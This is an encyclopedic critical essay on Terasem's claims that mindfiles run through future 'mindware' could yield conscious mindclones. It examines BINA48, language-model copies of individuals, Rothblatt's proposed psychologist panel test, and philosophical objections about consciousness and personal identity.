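# Criticism and reception of Terasem's mindclone claims

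## What Terasem claims about mindfiles and mindclones

Terasem is a small American movement within transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. Its members hold that future software could turn a detailed enough digital record of a person into a conscious continuation of that person. Martine Rothblatt, the lawyer and entrepreneur behind Sirius satellite radio and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, founded the movement with her wife, Bina. The name combines "earth" and "seed", and Terasem says it was inspired by Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, which feature an invented religion called Earthseed.

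The movement has worked through three non-profit organisations. The Rothblatts incorporated Terasem Movement, Inc. in 2002 to educate the public. In 2004 they added the Terasem Movement Foundation, which runs the mind-uploading work from Vermont, and Terasem Movement Transreligion, the religious branch, which also publishes the movement's journals. According to the Live Forever Club's directory entry *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, Terasem Movement, Inc. merged into the Foundation in April 2021. The Transreligion published a new issue of its *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* in 2026. "Cyberconsciousness" is Rothblatt's word for consciousness in software.

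### Three coined words and two hypotheses

A mindfile is a digital record of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. Mindware is software that would turn a mindfile into a working mind, and it had not been built when Terasem began. Terasem expects that running mindware on a mindfile would produce a mindclone, a conscious digital version of the person. Ulrike Reinhard, who made a series of explanatory videos with Rothblatt in 2010 and 2011, adds that mindware would interpolate, inferring what the person never recorded.

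LifeNaut, the Foundation's website for storing mindfiles, defines a mindfile more modestly, as a "database of personal reflections" in video, images, audio and documents (quoted in Ruben Novoa's *Mindfile and Mindware*, 2025). Anybody can make one in an afternoon. A folder of photographs and diary entries is a mindfile in Rothblatt's sense only if it contains the person's mannerisms and values, and whether it does is a large part of what Terasem set out to test.

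Terasem states two hypotheses on LifeNaut's consent form. The first is that future mindware could create a "conscious analog" of a person from sufficiently detailed data about them. The second is that this analog could then move into a biological or nanotechnological body and have experiences comparable to those of someone born in the usual way. *Building Consciousness in BINA48* (Liz Publika, 2019) quotes both in an interview with Bruce Duncan, the Foundation's managing director since 2004. The hypotheses were public by January 2008, when First Things' *Marketing Transhumanism* (2008) mocked them ("Can they do that? Uh, no").

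Terasem has also stated the first hypothesis more boldly, as the claim that consciousness is "immanent" in the psychological measurements that make up a mindfile, and that the right mindware would draw it out. In the FUTURES Podcast episode *Robotic Mind Clones* (2020), Duncan compares this to light passing through a prism, with the algorithm as the prism and the mindfile as the source of the light. In the same interview, he describes the project as an attempt to prove the null hypothesis, that uploading a mind is impossible. That is a respectable way to set up an experiment, but the wording of the hypotheses makes it hard to carry out. They require "sufficiently detailed" data and future software, so a believer could always blame a failed mindclone on too little data or immature mindware.

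### What goes into a mindfile

For most of its history, Terasem ran two collection sites, LifeNaut and CyBeRev (short for Cybernetic Beingness Revival). The Foundation opened LifeNaut in 2006. Each site had about 500 participants in August 2011. Later figures for LifeNaut are much larger but inconsistent. Duncan told the FUTURES Podcast in December 2020 that over 15,000 people had signed up, while the Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that more than 45,000 had submitted material. Accounts are free and can sit nearly empty, so sign-ups are a poor measure of how many people have left a detailed record. In 2024, Terasem's developers merged the two sites under the LifeNaut name.

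People upload photographs, videos, writings, music and samples of their voice. Since 2010 they have also been able to buy a $99 kit, mail in cells from the inside of the cheek, and have the Foundation store them in liquid nitrogen as a "biofile". The biofile relates to the second hypothesis, since its DNA might someday be used to make a body.

The more systematic part of a mindfile consists of questionnaires, most of them created by William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who spent three decades as a programme director at the US National Science Foundation. *New Mindfile Questionnaires at LifeNaut* (Stevenson and Bainbridge, 2024) describes the current set. Four modules have 500 items each, and the user rates every item twice on a nine-point scale. In the module on the year 2100, for example, the items are predictions that the researchers distilled from the written forecasts of nearly 20,000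 people, and the user rates how likely each one is and how good or bad it would be. The other three modules cover beliefs, experiences and the user's own attributes. Two further tests, of 120 and 486 questions, measure the "Big Five", the broad dimensions many psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

The same article reports that users of the older CyBeRev version gave both ratings at once by clicking on an eight-by-eight grid. Their answers bunched in the four corners. Many people were choosing from something closer to four options than 64, and so recorded much less about themselves than the form allowed. Stevenson and Bainbridge blamed decision fatigue and split the grid into two separate scales with a neutral midpoint. They expected better answers but had not yet tested this.

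Novoa, a neuroradiologist and the Transreligion's vice president, estimates that twenty minutes a day for about five years makes a strong mindfile. He recommends keeping a daily diary, completing all of Bainbridge's questionnaires, and recording short clips of everyday behaviour rather than holiday footage. He also cautions that people who leave out painful or shameful experiences may distort the personality later reconstructed from the file. Luke Robert Mason, the podcast's host, pressed Duncan on a similar point, that a person's own memories give only part of who they are. Duncan agreed that a robust mindfile might require the courage to invite other people's views, and Novoa's process includes a stage for contributions from friends, family and colleagues. Bainbridge goes further in the 2025 issue of the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, arguing that preservation has to connect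 the records of people who knew each other, because minds are full of shared culture and events.

### The first mindware

Terasem began with adapted chatbot software. LifeNaut's early chatbot could read a user's profile and answer general-knowledge questions, and the site could animate a photograph of the user as an avatar that "learned" from conversation. Terasem promised that later versions would draw inferences from the rest of the mindfile. The best-known product of this approach is BINA48, a talking robot head. Hanson Robotics modelled it on Bina Rothblatt, and Terasem released it in 2010. Duncan says that BINA48 illustrates the idea but does not prove it.

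It has never been quite clear who was supposed to write the real software. According to the Addison Independent, another Vermont newspaper, the Foundation was not developing it and expected it to come from general advances in artificial intelligence. In 2020, however, Duncan said the Foundation was now concentrating on a universal program that could animate anybody's mindfile. Five years later Novoa wrote that "no true MindWare currently exists". He proposes joining a large language model to ACT-R, a long-established computer model of how people remember and reason.

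Language models have changed what an imitation of a person can sound like. Stevenson and Bainbridge gave ChatGPT a list of the predictions that a respondent had rated most positively, asked it questions about them, and concluded that chatbots "are becoming a reasonable means for emulating the person documented in a mindfile". Terasem's writers distinguish such emulation from the more ambitious goal of producing a conscious mindclone. Giulio Prisco, who co-edits the journal, told a Terasem colloquium in December 2025 that AI systems would eventually warrant recognition as persons, but that he did not mean today's language models.

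### The contrast with whole brain emulation

Discussions of "mind uploading" often conflate Terasem's proposal with whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate it, on the theory that a working copy of the brain will do whatever the original did. The scan would have to capture the relevant properties of some 86 billion neurons and the connections among them. Terasem captures none of this. "We're not recreating a brain", Duncan told Publika.

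Terasem's approach and brain emulation face different objections. Doubts that a living brain could ever be scanned finely enough do not apply to Terasem, which does not need a scan. The objection that a diary, videos and questionnaires leave out most of a mind is serious for Terasem but does not apply to brain emulation. To test reconstruction methods, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, generates artificial brains whose structure is known exactly, so researchers can see where the methods go wrong. Mindfiles have no comparable reference to check against. The nearest is the person, but Terasem plans to have psychologists compare the software with the mindfile instead.

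### Why a mindfile might be enough

Rothblatt's best-known argument compares creating a mind to achieving flight. Once engineers understood how a wing produces lift, they could build an aeroplane without a bird's feathers or, as Duncan puts it, the 600 little bones. Rothblatt argues that software might similarly produce a mind without copying a brain.

The flight analogy is an answer to anyone who assumes that only a faithful copy of the biology could work, but it is weaker as support for mindclones in particular. Engineers knew what lift was and could see whether a machine had left the ground, whereas Duncan concedes in the same conversation that "no one really can define consciousness". The analogy also has no equivalent of the individual, since an aeroplane is not a version of any particular bird, while Terasem's promise concerns particular people.

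Rothblatt argues that personality comes down to a limited number of traits, and that everything a person remembers might fit into a few gigabytes. These claims make most sense if mindware would supply whatever human minds have in common and the mindfile would supply what makes one person differ from the next. The mindfile could then be small.

Take the traits first. Suppose there are 24 of them and that any one personality is a matter of which four stand out. The number of ways to choose four from 24, when the order does not matter, is

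(24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 255,024 / 24 = 10,626.

So a short list of traits yields a lot of variety, but not enough to tell individuals apart. With eight billion people in the world, about 750,000 would share each combination. Software could easily fix this by scoring all 24 traits on LifeNaut's nine-point scale. That would allow 9^24 possible profiles, or roughly 80 billion trillion, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

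A large number of possible profiles does not show that any of them reproduces a given person. A passport number identifies its holder uniquely but contains almost nothing about what the holder is like. To show that software with a person's profile would think and act as she does, one needs evidence that the traits in the profile determine how she thinks and acts, and the number of possible profiles is not such evidence. The way psychologists identify traits gives some reason to doubt that they do. Psychologists look for answers that rise and fall together across thousands of people and keep the few dimensions that account for most of the pattern, so whatever is peculiar to one person tends to drop out. The list of traits has also changed over time. The psychologist Raymond Cattell reported 12 factors in 1945 and later 16, before other researchers settled on five.

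Rothblatt can reply that a person's peculiarities are in their memories, which is why a mindfile holds recollections as well as scores. As a claim about storage, the estimate of a few gigabytes is reasonable, and any cheap memory card could hold that much. Three gigabytes spread over seventy years of sixteen-hour days is about two bytes a second, or two typed letters, which is a plausible rate for what a person remembers, as opposed to everything they see.

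Collecting that much information from a person is harder. A user who completes all four of Bainbridge's modules and both Big Five tests gives about 4,600 answers on a nine-point scale, which amounts to less than two kilobytes of information. Novoa's five-year regime takes about 600 hours. Someone who typed without pause at forty words a minute for all of them would produce around nine megabytes of text, and three gigabytes is several hundred times more. Video would make up the difference in minutes, but most of the data would record irrelevant details such as wallpaper and lighting. By Rothblatt's own estimate, then, even a diligent user writes down a small fraction of what they remember, and mindware has to infer the rest. That may be possible to a degree, since people are predictable in many ways and much of what anyone remembers is common knowledge. How much mindware can infer has to be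 tested, and can't be worked out from the size of a human memory.

### The claim in three steps

Put together, Terasem's case has this form:

1. Mindware running on a sufficiently detailed mindfile will produce software that closely resembles the person recorded.
2. If the resemblance is close enough, it is good evidence that the software is conscious.
3. The conscious software continues the identity of the person recorded, so that he or she has in some sense survived.

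Critics attack these claims separately because each could be false even if the ones before it were true. A perfect mimic of a dead person might have no experiences, and even a conscious one might be a new person with the same memories and turns of phrase.

Terasem's wording is inconsistent about whether a mindclone would be the original person. The hypotheses on the consent form refer to an "analog" of a person, which need not be that person. But CyBeRev's participants stated on their form whether they consented to be "revived" as a cyberconsciousness, which implies that the same person would return.

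## Whether the software resembles its subject, and whether the proposed test could show it

Resemblance is the easiest of Terasem's three steps to check, because people who know someone can say whether a machine sounds like them. For years, BINA48 was the obvious machine to check. Rothblatt commissioned it after meeting David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, at a conference on transhumanism. From 2007, Hanson's staff visited Bina Rothblatt at her homes, filmed her talking about her memories, thoughts and wishes, and loaded the results into the robot from their offices in Texas. The 48 in its name is Bina Rothblatt's age when the work began.

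### What journalists heard from BINA48

Amy Harmon, who interviewed BINA48 for the New York Times in 2010, struggled to hold a sustained conversation with it. Jon Ronson had the same trouble a year later and described it in GQ's *Robots Say the Damnedest Things* (2011). At first the robot could not cope with the word "Bina". Duncan adjusted it to Ronson's English accent, and Ronson then questioned it for three hours. Most of its answers were disconnected. For example, it offered to sing him a song, but when he accepted, it said it could handle almost anything but that.

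Late in the day, Ronson asked the robot where it had grown up. It said California and, after some prompting, told him about a brother who had been a medic in Vietnam and had seen friends killed. The brother did well for about ten years, then broke down, ended up on the street, and called the family only to ask for money. Ronson felt that the real Bina, who avoided the press, was talking to him through the machine. Then the robot began repeating a few sentences about a robot body and its love for Martine.

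Rothblatt later told Ronson that the story was all true. This is the best evidence of resemblance in his account, but it is weaker than it seems, because Bina could have told the same story to Hanson's interviewers, and then a recording of the interview would contain it too. A true anecdote can't show that the software would answer as Bina would when asked something nobody has ever asked her, which is what Terasem needs it to do.

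At least one of the robot's answers probably did not come from Bina. It said its favourite book was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's work on minds and formal systems. Ronson knew Bina only from a video, but he thought this sounded like a programmer's choice and asked Duncan whether someone at Hanson Robotics had slipped it in. Duncan replied that BINA48 had more than one "parent". He said Bina was its "higher key" but Hanson's staff had influenced it too, and he saw its shifts between these influences as a sign of intelligence.

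This contamination makes BINA48 nearly useless as evidence. If we attribute the answers that fit Bina to her mindfile and the rest to the programmers, no answer can count against the likeness. Asking Bina the same questions separately and comparing her answers with BINA48's would avoid this problem.

The artist Stephanie Dinkins, who began recording her conversations with BINA48 in 2014, criticised the robot's answers about race as thin for a machine modelled on a Black woman, Bina Rothblatt. Losing what Bina Rothblatt knows about race is a more serious error than getting her favourite book wrong, because that knowledge may shape many of her memories and opinions.

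Terasem's people acknowledged that the BINA48 robot did not work well. Duncan told Ronson to think of it as a three-year-old, who gets distracted and seems to live in a different world. That may excuse its conversation, but not a lack of likeness, because nobody expects a three-year-old to resemble a particular woman of 48. Rothblatt compared BINA48 to an automobile of the 1890s, which splutters and might blow up but could encourage the next Henry Ford. Her reply is better because it implies that later machines will do the same things properly.

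### Copies made with language models

Software can now pass for human in conversation. In one recent version of the Turing test, where a judge exchanges text messages and decides who is human, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of games. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and then considers whether a program can pass for one particular person, which is the question that matters for Terasem.

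Their lead author supplied something very like a mindfile: 434,085 messages from about a decade of his chats, a 120-question Big Five test, a profile of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used all of it to chat in his place. Twenty friends each exchanged messages with him and with the copy for up to ten minutes, believing both were human, and 13 picked the real man. In separate games, the copy competed against a friend imitating him, and 7 of 10 judges chose the copy.

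If twenty people guessed at random, 13 or more would be right about 13% of the time, so the study does not show whether friends can tell the copy from the man. The friends' comments are more informative. They noticed that the copy overused his emojis, repeated his catchphrases, and let an insult pass when he would have pushed back. One friend recognised the real man by a remark about a trip they had taken to New Orleans. The copy was given the same remark but did not follow up on it.

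Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, ran a larger experiment, with 114 participants and over a thousand three-minute chats. Participants talked either with someone they knew or with a copy of that person. The best copy was a small language model trained on the person's messages and given a searchable memory. It passed in 44% of its chats. The real people passed in 71%, which means they failed to convince their own acquaintances in almost three chats out of ten.

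How well a judge knows the subject makes a great difference. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several copies of one volunteer from ten years of private messages and mixed their replies with the real ones. Seven friends who had each known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first more often than those of any copy. Five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer did not, and significantly preferred one copy's replies to the real ones. A copy can evidently be plausible without being accurate, and only people who know the subject well will notice.

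All these copies ran on models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so copies built on newer models may well do better. The chats were also short. Studies of questionnaire answers are more precise, and they are more relevant to Terasem because Bainbridge's modules are also questionnaires.

Such studies report impressive accuracy. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes copies of over 2,000 people, made by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The copies predicted further answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, copies reached 83% of people's own consistency when made from long interviews, 82% when made from surveys and 86% when made from both.

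However, copies given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached 74% in the same research, so most of the score can be achieved without any other information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* sample to take part in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, and put the same questions to their copies.

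| What the program had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error, as a fraction of the answer scale. Hundreds of answers improved it by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, which was not statistically significant. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others have copies that also answer higher, with 1 as a perfect match. Personal data clearly improved the correlation, but 0.2 is still low. The copies' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they were copying. This is the same kind of contamination as in BINA48, but it comes from the millions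 of people a language model has learned from rather than from a handful of Hanson's programmers.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) convincingly explains how a copy can be so accurate and yet so unlike its subject. Suppose people rate some prediction 6 out of 9 on average, and Ana rates it 8. A program that answers 6 for everybody is only two points off for Ana and closer for most other people, so it will score well while containing no information about her. To find out what information a copy contains about Ana, one has to subtract the average and see whether the copy predicts her extra two points.

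When Ahn and colleagues did this in four datasets, the copies explained between 2% and 11% of the variation that remained. In all four, giving the average human answer every time was more accurate than using the copies. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality questionnaires, that low average error is not in itself evidence of individualised behaviour. *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026) likewise found, in a test with product concepts, that copies of knowledge workers matched the spread of opinion in the group but not the individuals they were modelled on.

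Terasem could correctly object that people are inconsistent, so nothing could predict all of Ana's deviations. Ahn and colleagues measured this inconsistency using 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the variation was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions rather than due to a general habit of answering high or low. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the copies recovered about 10%.

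General progress in language models did not close the gap by itself, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on this measure than the older GPT-4.1. But the personal records contained more information than the models used. When Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary statistical regression to the same records, it explained 9% of the variation in one dataset and 15% in another, compared with 4% and 5% for the language model. The regression had an advantage, because it could also learn from how other participants had answered each question. Still, the result suggests that some of the failure lies in the software and not in the questionnaires, which is roughly what a believer in mindfiles would hope.

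None of these researchers tested a Terasem mindfile, and a diligent user's file would contain diaries and video that the questionnaire studies lacked. But Terasem has little data of its own to compare with their results. Novoa's 2025 progress report, in the Terasem Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, contains no measurement of how closely any program resembles any person.

### The panel test

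Terasem has had a plan for such a measurement since before BINA48's release. Rothblatt (2008) presented an early version in one of the movement's journals, and she examined the design more critically in a 2012 paper, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*. The panel test runs roughly as follows:

1. A volunteer builds a mindfile.
2. Psychologists study the mindfile and assess the mind it records.
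3. Mindware, once somebody has written it, runs on the mindfile.
4. Psychologists interview the resulting software. The 2008 version allows 25 hours, spread over a year.
5. If the psychologists judge the two minds equivalent, the software passes.

Rothblatt means a pass to count as evidence of consciousness as well as likeness, though the two are separate questions. She uses psychologists because nobody can observe another mind directly, and society already trusts them to judge what it can't observe. Courts ask experts whether a defendant knew right from wrong, and doctors ask them whether a patient is competent to consent. She took the 25 hours from transgender medicine, where, as she described it, surgeons would not operate until two psychologists had each spent that long with the patient over a year and confirmed a persistent wish to change sex. She adds that there is nothing special about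 the number.

In each of these precedents, though, the psychologist examines the person whose mind is in question, whereas the panel in the proposed test need never meet the volunteer. Rothblatt concedes that the test compares the software with the mindfile and not with the person. This is the test's most serious flaw, because the software itself runs on the mindfile.

For example, suppose Clara answers 1,000 questions on a nine-point scale. Her friends put 900 of the answers into a mindfile and set aside the other 100. They then write a simple program that looks up each question and returns the stored answer. Tested against the mindfile, it scores 900 out of 900. It has no stored answers to the other 100 questions, and if it guesses at random, it will match about 11 of them. The perfect score is no evidence that the program could answer new questions as Clara would, because it would have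 got the same score whatever Clara was like.

A panel that rewards agreement with the file would rank the program above the real Clara. People change their minds and misremember, so if she took the questionnaire again next month, she would contradict some of her 900 answers and score lower than a lookup table that repeated them.

Rothblatt could reply that psychologists do more than check stored answers. In 25 hours of conversation they would ask about many things the mindfile doesn't cover, and a lookup table would soon have no answer to give. That rules out the real-life equivalents of my trivial program, but when the software says something new about Clara, the psychologists have no record to check it against and can only judge whether it sounds like her. In Guo and colleagues' study, strangers preferred a copy's replies to the volunteer's real ones. The psychologists would know Clara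 better than those strangers knew the volunteer, but not as her friends do.

Terasem could withhold part of every mindfile before running the software, then check the software's answers against the withheld ones. This would work even for someone who has died. Terasem would also need two comparisons to judge whether a score was good. Suppose the software matches 60 of Clara's 100 withheld answers. If giving the most popular answer every time would match 45, and Clara herself would match 70 on a second attempt, then the software has covered 15 of the 25 points between knowing nothing personal about her and being as consistent as she is.

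An interview panel would also need to interview some real people under the same conditions, without being told which subjects were people and which were software. Otherwise it would not know how often it rejected a genuine person. Real people convinced their acquaintances in only 71% of Shi and colleagues' chats, and when Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play their game without any software, the judge identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds.

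The panel test is not blind in this way. The psychologists know that they are assessing software and what its makers hope to show. Rothblatt also concedes that key parameters have not been set, so there is no agreed point at which two minds count as equivalent. She would exclude psychologists who rule out cyberconsciousness in advance. This is defensible, because no performance could change their minds, and courts dismiss jurors for similar reasons. But then she should also exclude psychologists who would accept any fluent program, because removing only the firmest sceptics makes a pass more likely.

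In 2008 she suggested that software could replace one or both sets of psychologists. That would save money, but it would not make the judgement more reliable. Guo and colleagues used human judges because they considered ratings by other language models insufficient for deciding whether a copy is indistinguishable from its subject.

Quay (2025), in *Clankers in My View*, doubts that human psychologists would refuse to recognise virtual beings for long. The article, an extract from his book *The Transhumanist Temptation*, appeared in The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute. Rothblatt's precedent is the role psychologists played in deciding who could change sex. Quay argues that this gatekeeping has since fallen out of favour, and that activists now threaten the careers of therapists who do not affirm a patient's gender identity. He expects the same to happen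 once virtual beings demand recognition.

Quay's account of transgender medicine is partisan, and the extract gives no evidence for it. Many clinicians would say that the old requirements put needless obstacles in front of patients and that relaxing them was an improvement. His worry about the panel does not depend on who is right. Psychologists who had spent a year talking to software that pleaded for recognition, perhaps while a grieving family waited for the verdict, would find it hard to say no, and harder still without a pass mark, because any likeness could then be close enough.

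## Whether a mindclone would be conscious and the same person

Even if a panel of psychologists judged the software equivalent to the mind in the mindfile, Terasem would still have to show that the software is conscious and that it is the person who made the mindfile rather than somebody new.

Few well-known philosophers or AI researchers have addressed Terasem directly. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller's *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012) appeared alongside Rothblatt's account of her experiment in the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, but it criticises brain emulation and never mentions Terasem. Most other academics who have argued about uploading were also discussing brains, and some of their arguments change when the upload is based on a diary and a questionnaire instead.

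### Equivalent behaviour and equivalent experience

Rothblatt's argument that a mindclone would be conscious is meant to avoid defining consciousness. Everybody accepts that the person who made the mindfile is conscious. If experts agree that the software is equivalent to that person's mind, she argues, then the software is conscious too, whatever consciousness turns out to be.

The argument works only if the mindclone is equivalent to the person in whatever makes the person conscious. Consciousness might come with the behaviour they share, or it might depend on internal workings that the mindclone lacks. The psychologists can't tell which, because they observe only behaviour. Rothblatt concedes that a successful experiment would not prove true equivalence.

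In *What Is Cyberconsciousness?* (2009), Martine Rothblatt defines consciousness as a continuum of abilities to be autonomous and empathetic. Under her definition, three or more experts in mental health or medical ethics decide by consensus how far a subject has these abilities. She thinks many philosophers use too weak a definition, that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. That definition might count a fish as conscious, whereas she thinks most people also expect an independent will and a conscience.

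That makes Rothblatt's standard stricter, but it doesn't address sceptics' main doubt about software, which is that a mindclone would talk sensibly about conscience and feel nothing. Her definition does require feelings, but her experts would have to infer them from the same conversation.

Rothblatt compares the experts who would judge whether a mindclone is conscious to a jury deciding what a defendant intended. But a jury assumes that the defendant can have intentions, and whether a mindclone can is in dispute. Rothblatt also admits that a jury can get intent wrong and that an expert verdict on consciousness is not fully objective. If so, the experts could be wrong about whether a mindclone is conscious, and their agreement can't be what makes it conscious.

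The panel's verdict would also depend on its members. According to *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade. In a reply to Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the Brain Preservation Foundation quotes him as counting nine major theories of consciousness and calling uploading "a pipedream".

Passing a test for consciousness is stronger evidence that a mindclone is conscious if an unconscious mimic would rarely pass. Suppose you initially give a mindclone a 10% chance of being conscious, and you expect a conscious one to pass 90% of the time. A pass raises your estimate to about 91% if a mimic would pass 1% of the time, but only to about 11% if a mimic would pass 80% of the time.

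Terasem has no figure for this, and there is reason to fear it is high, because a mindfile contains the person's own descriptions of what they felt. A diary kept through a bereavement, for example, gives the software most of what it needs to talk movingly about grief, whether or not it feels any.

### Hauskeller and Edelman

Hauskeller doubts that even an exact functional copy of a brain would have experiences like the original's, if it had any. He cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a modern author composes passages that match parts of *Don Quixote* word for word but mean something different. Hauskeller thinks a brain and its copy might similarly have the same structure but different experiences, though he admits this is "perhaps unlikely".

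Hauskeller's comparison with the two versions of *Don Quixote* is not a very strong objection to brain emulation. The versions differ in meaning because different people wrote them in different centuries, but it is unclear why a brain's history should affect its experiences except through its present structure. If a copy reproduced every mechanism in the brain, Hauskeller would still need to explain what was missing.

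Terasem can't make that reply, because it copies none of the mechanisms. A mindfile might record that a woman finds the colour blue calming, and mindware might give the same answer through a process quite unlike hers. The file would not show whether blue looked the same to the software as it did to her, or whether the software experienced blue at all.

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had a more specific reason to think the process matters. As *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) explains, he argued in *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992) that the brain works by selection, not instruction. In his view, experience strengthens some groups of neurons at the expense of others, somewhat as natural selection favours some animals over others, and the brain has no program to follow. He concluded that computer models of the mind were mistaken.

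His contrast fits the hand-written programs of 1992 better than it fits a modern neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote. A program can also simulate selection, so to rule out conscious software, Edelman's followers would have to show that simulated selection is not enough. But he identifies something that might matter to consciousness and that a panel could never detect by asking questions.

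### The functionalist reply

Rothblatt dismisses the warning that the brain is not a computer. According to a Kirkus review of her 2014 book, *Virtually Human*, she argues that unless consciousness is a mystical phenomenon, it must emerge from the physical interaction of neurons. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, she adds that once we can explain how neurons produce feelings, the only remaining question is whether the answer is different for software.

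Her charge is fair against anyone who insists on biology and can't say what it contributes. But a process can be physical without software being able to carry it out. Digestion, for example, isn't mystical, yet a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. Kastrup (2023), in *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*, makes a related point about the burden of proof. He accepts that logic doesn't limit consciousness to living things, but says that logic also allows a teapot in orbit around Saturn, and that we need some positive reason to take either idea seriously.

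Functionalists argue that a mind could be recreated in a computer. *Can we upload our minds?* (2013), a commentary on Hauskeller's paper, outlines their argument that a mind is a set of functional relationships among parts, and that those relationships can exist in more than one material. In *Can computers become conscious?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supports this view with a familiar thought experiment. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, and asks whether there would be "some magical moment" at which consciousness disappeared. If there is no such moment, a brain made entirely of chips would be conscious.

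The philosopher Ned Block tried to show that functionalism leads to an absurd conclusion by imagining the population of China exchanging signals as neurons do. It seems incredible that this would give the country a mind. Hauskeller, though critical of uploading, doesn't think the thought experiment refutes functionalism, since nobody has carried it out and our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

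But functionalism, even if true, does not imply that a mindclone would be conscious. Aaronson's chips preserve the brain's organisation because each one does exactly what its neuron did. A mindfile contains no record of that organisation, and two programs can give identical answers while working differently inside. A functionalist could therefore expect a brain emulation to be conscious but deny that a mindclone would be, even if it had passed every interview.

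Rothblatt's best reply is that mindware would supply the organisation. In *What is Mindware?*, Rothblatt writes that mindware without a mindfile would think and feel only as much as a newborn baby. This is more plausible than Terasem's claim that consciousness is "immanent" in a person's psychological measurements, but it makes the panel test largely irrelevant. If mindware can feel before it has a mindfile, the way to find out whether it is conscious is to study how it works. Comparing it with a mindfile would only show whom it resembles. The same mindware running on a fictional character's diary would presumably be just as conscious, though it would not resemble a real person.

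Terasem's writers have not settled whether a mindclone would be conscious. The 2025 volume of the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* includes an article on consciousness based in electromagnetic fields. If consciousness depended on such fields, whether a mindclone was conscious would depend on its hardware as well as its software.

### The teenager and the adult

Suppose a mindclone is conscious. In an essay for IEET on what she calls "techno-immortality", Rothblatt offers a proof that it is the same person as the original. Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the key memories and characteristic patterns of thought in their brain, and *c* a mindclone with the same memories and patterns. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*.

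The logic is valid (Rothblatt calls it the associative law, though it is really transitivity), but both premises are doubtful. The first assumes that a person is their memories and patterns of thought, which her critics deny. The second is not strictly true even on her own account. In *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person's Mind?* (2011), she answers the title question with "It can't be." And near-equality, unlike equality, is not transitive. If something keeps 98% of its contents each year, each year's version is nearly the same as the last, but after 35 years only about 49% of the original is left.

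Rothblatt replies that a mindclone need not match the original perfectly to be the same person, because people change too. An adult has forgotten most of what she did as a teenager and holds different opinions, yet nobody doubts that she is the same person.

This is a good answer to anyone who does demand a perfect match, but it doesn't show that a mindclone is the same person, because in ordinary life everything that might matter to identity continues together. The adult has the teenager's memories, but also the same body and brain, which have been alive the whole time. To find out which of these makes her the same person, we need cases where some continue without the others.

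Rothblatt argues that identity can survive gaps in the pattern of a person's mind, since we do not doubt the identity of people with amnesia or dementia, except perhaps in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. But these patients may have lost much of that pattern, while their living bodies plainly continue, so the example supports her opponents' view more than her own.

Hauskeller draws a distinction that Rothblatt needs to address: "what I am is one thing, that I am quite another". He thinks a person's character might change beyond recognition while the same subject goes on having the experiences. He also finds it conceivable that a new subject could have all of a person's memories and jokes without being that person.

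### When the original is still alive

Terasem's plan allows a mindclone to start while the person is still alive. Suppose Ruth activates hers on Monday morning and then goes to the dentist while the mindclone talks to her sister. By lunchtime, only Ruth has a sore jaw. If she dies of a heart attack on Thursday, the mindclone's existence doesn't make this any less of a death for her.

If Ruth had left instructions to activate the mindclone on Friday instead, while she was still alive, the software and the mindfile could have been the same. It is hard to see how waiting until she was dead could turn a second person into Ruth.

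Rothblatt has been answering this objection since at least *What Are Mindclones?* (2009). She reports that people at her talks would say that surely she would not agree to be killed in favour of her mindclone. She replied that if the mindclone could have a body as good as hers, she would be no worse off, "save for the trauma of the killing". This reply is at least consistent with her view that a mindclone turns one person in one body into one person in two places, much as a telephone lets a voice be in two places at once.

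Rothblatt accuses the questioners of arguing in a circle by assuming that a person is a body. But her assumption that a person is a pattern is just as circular, and the objection doesn't depend on what persons are made of. After Monday morning there are two streams of experience, and neither Ruth nor the mindclone has both, whereas on a telephone call there is still only one speaker.

Rothblatt expects that most originals and mindclones would continuously synchronise a shared mindfile. This might keep them alike, but the original's mind is not stored in the mindfile. Unless some further technology could write into the original's brain, the original would learn what the mindclone did that morning by hearing or reading about it, as with a sister's morning.

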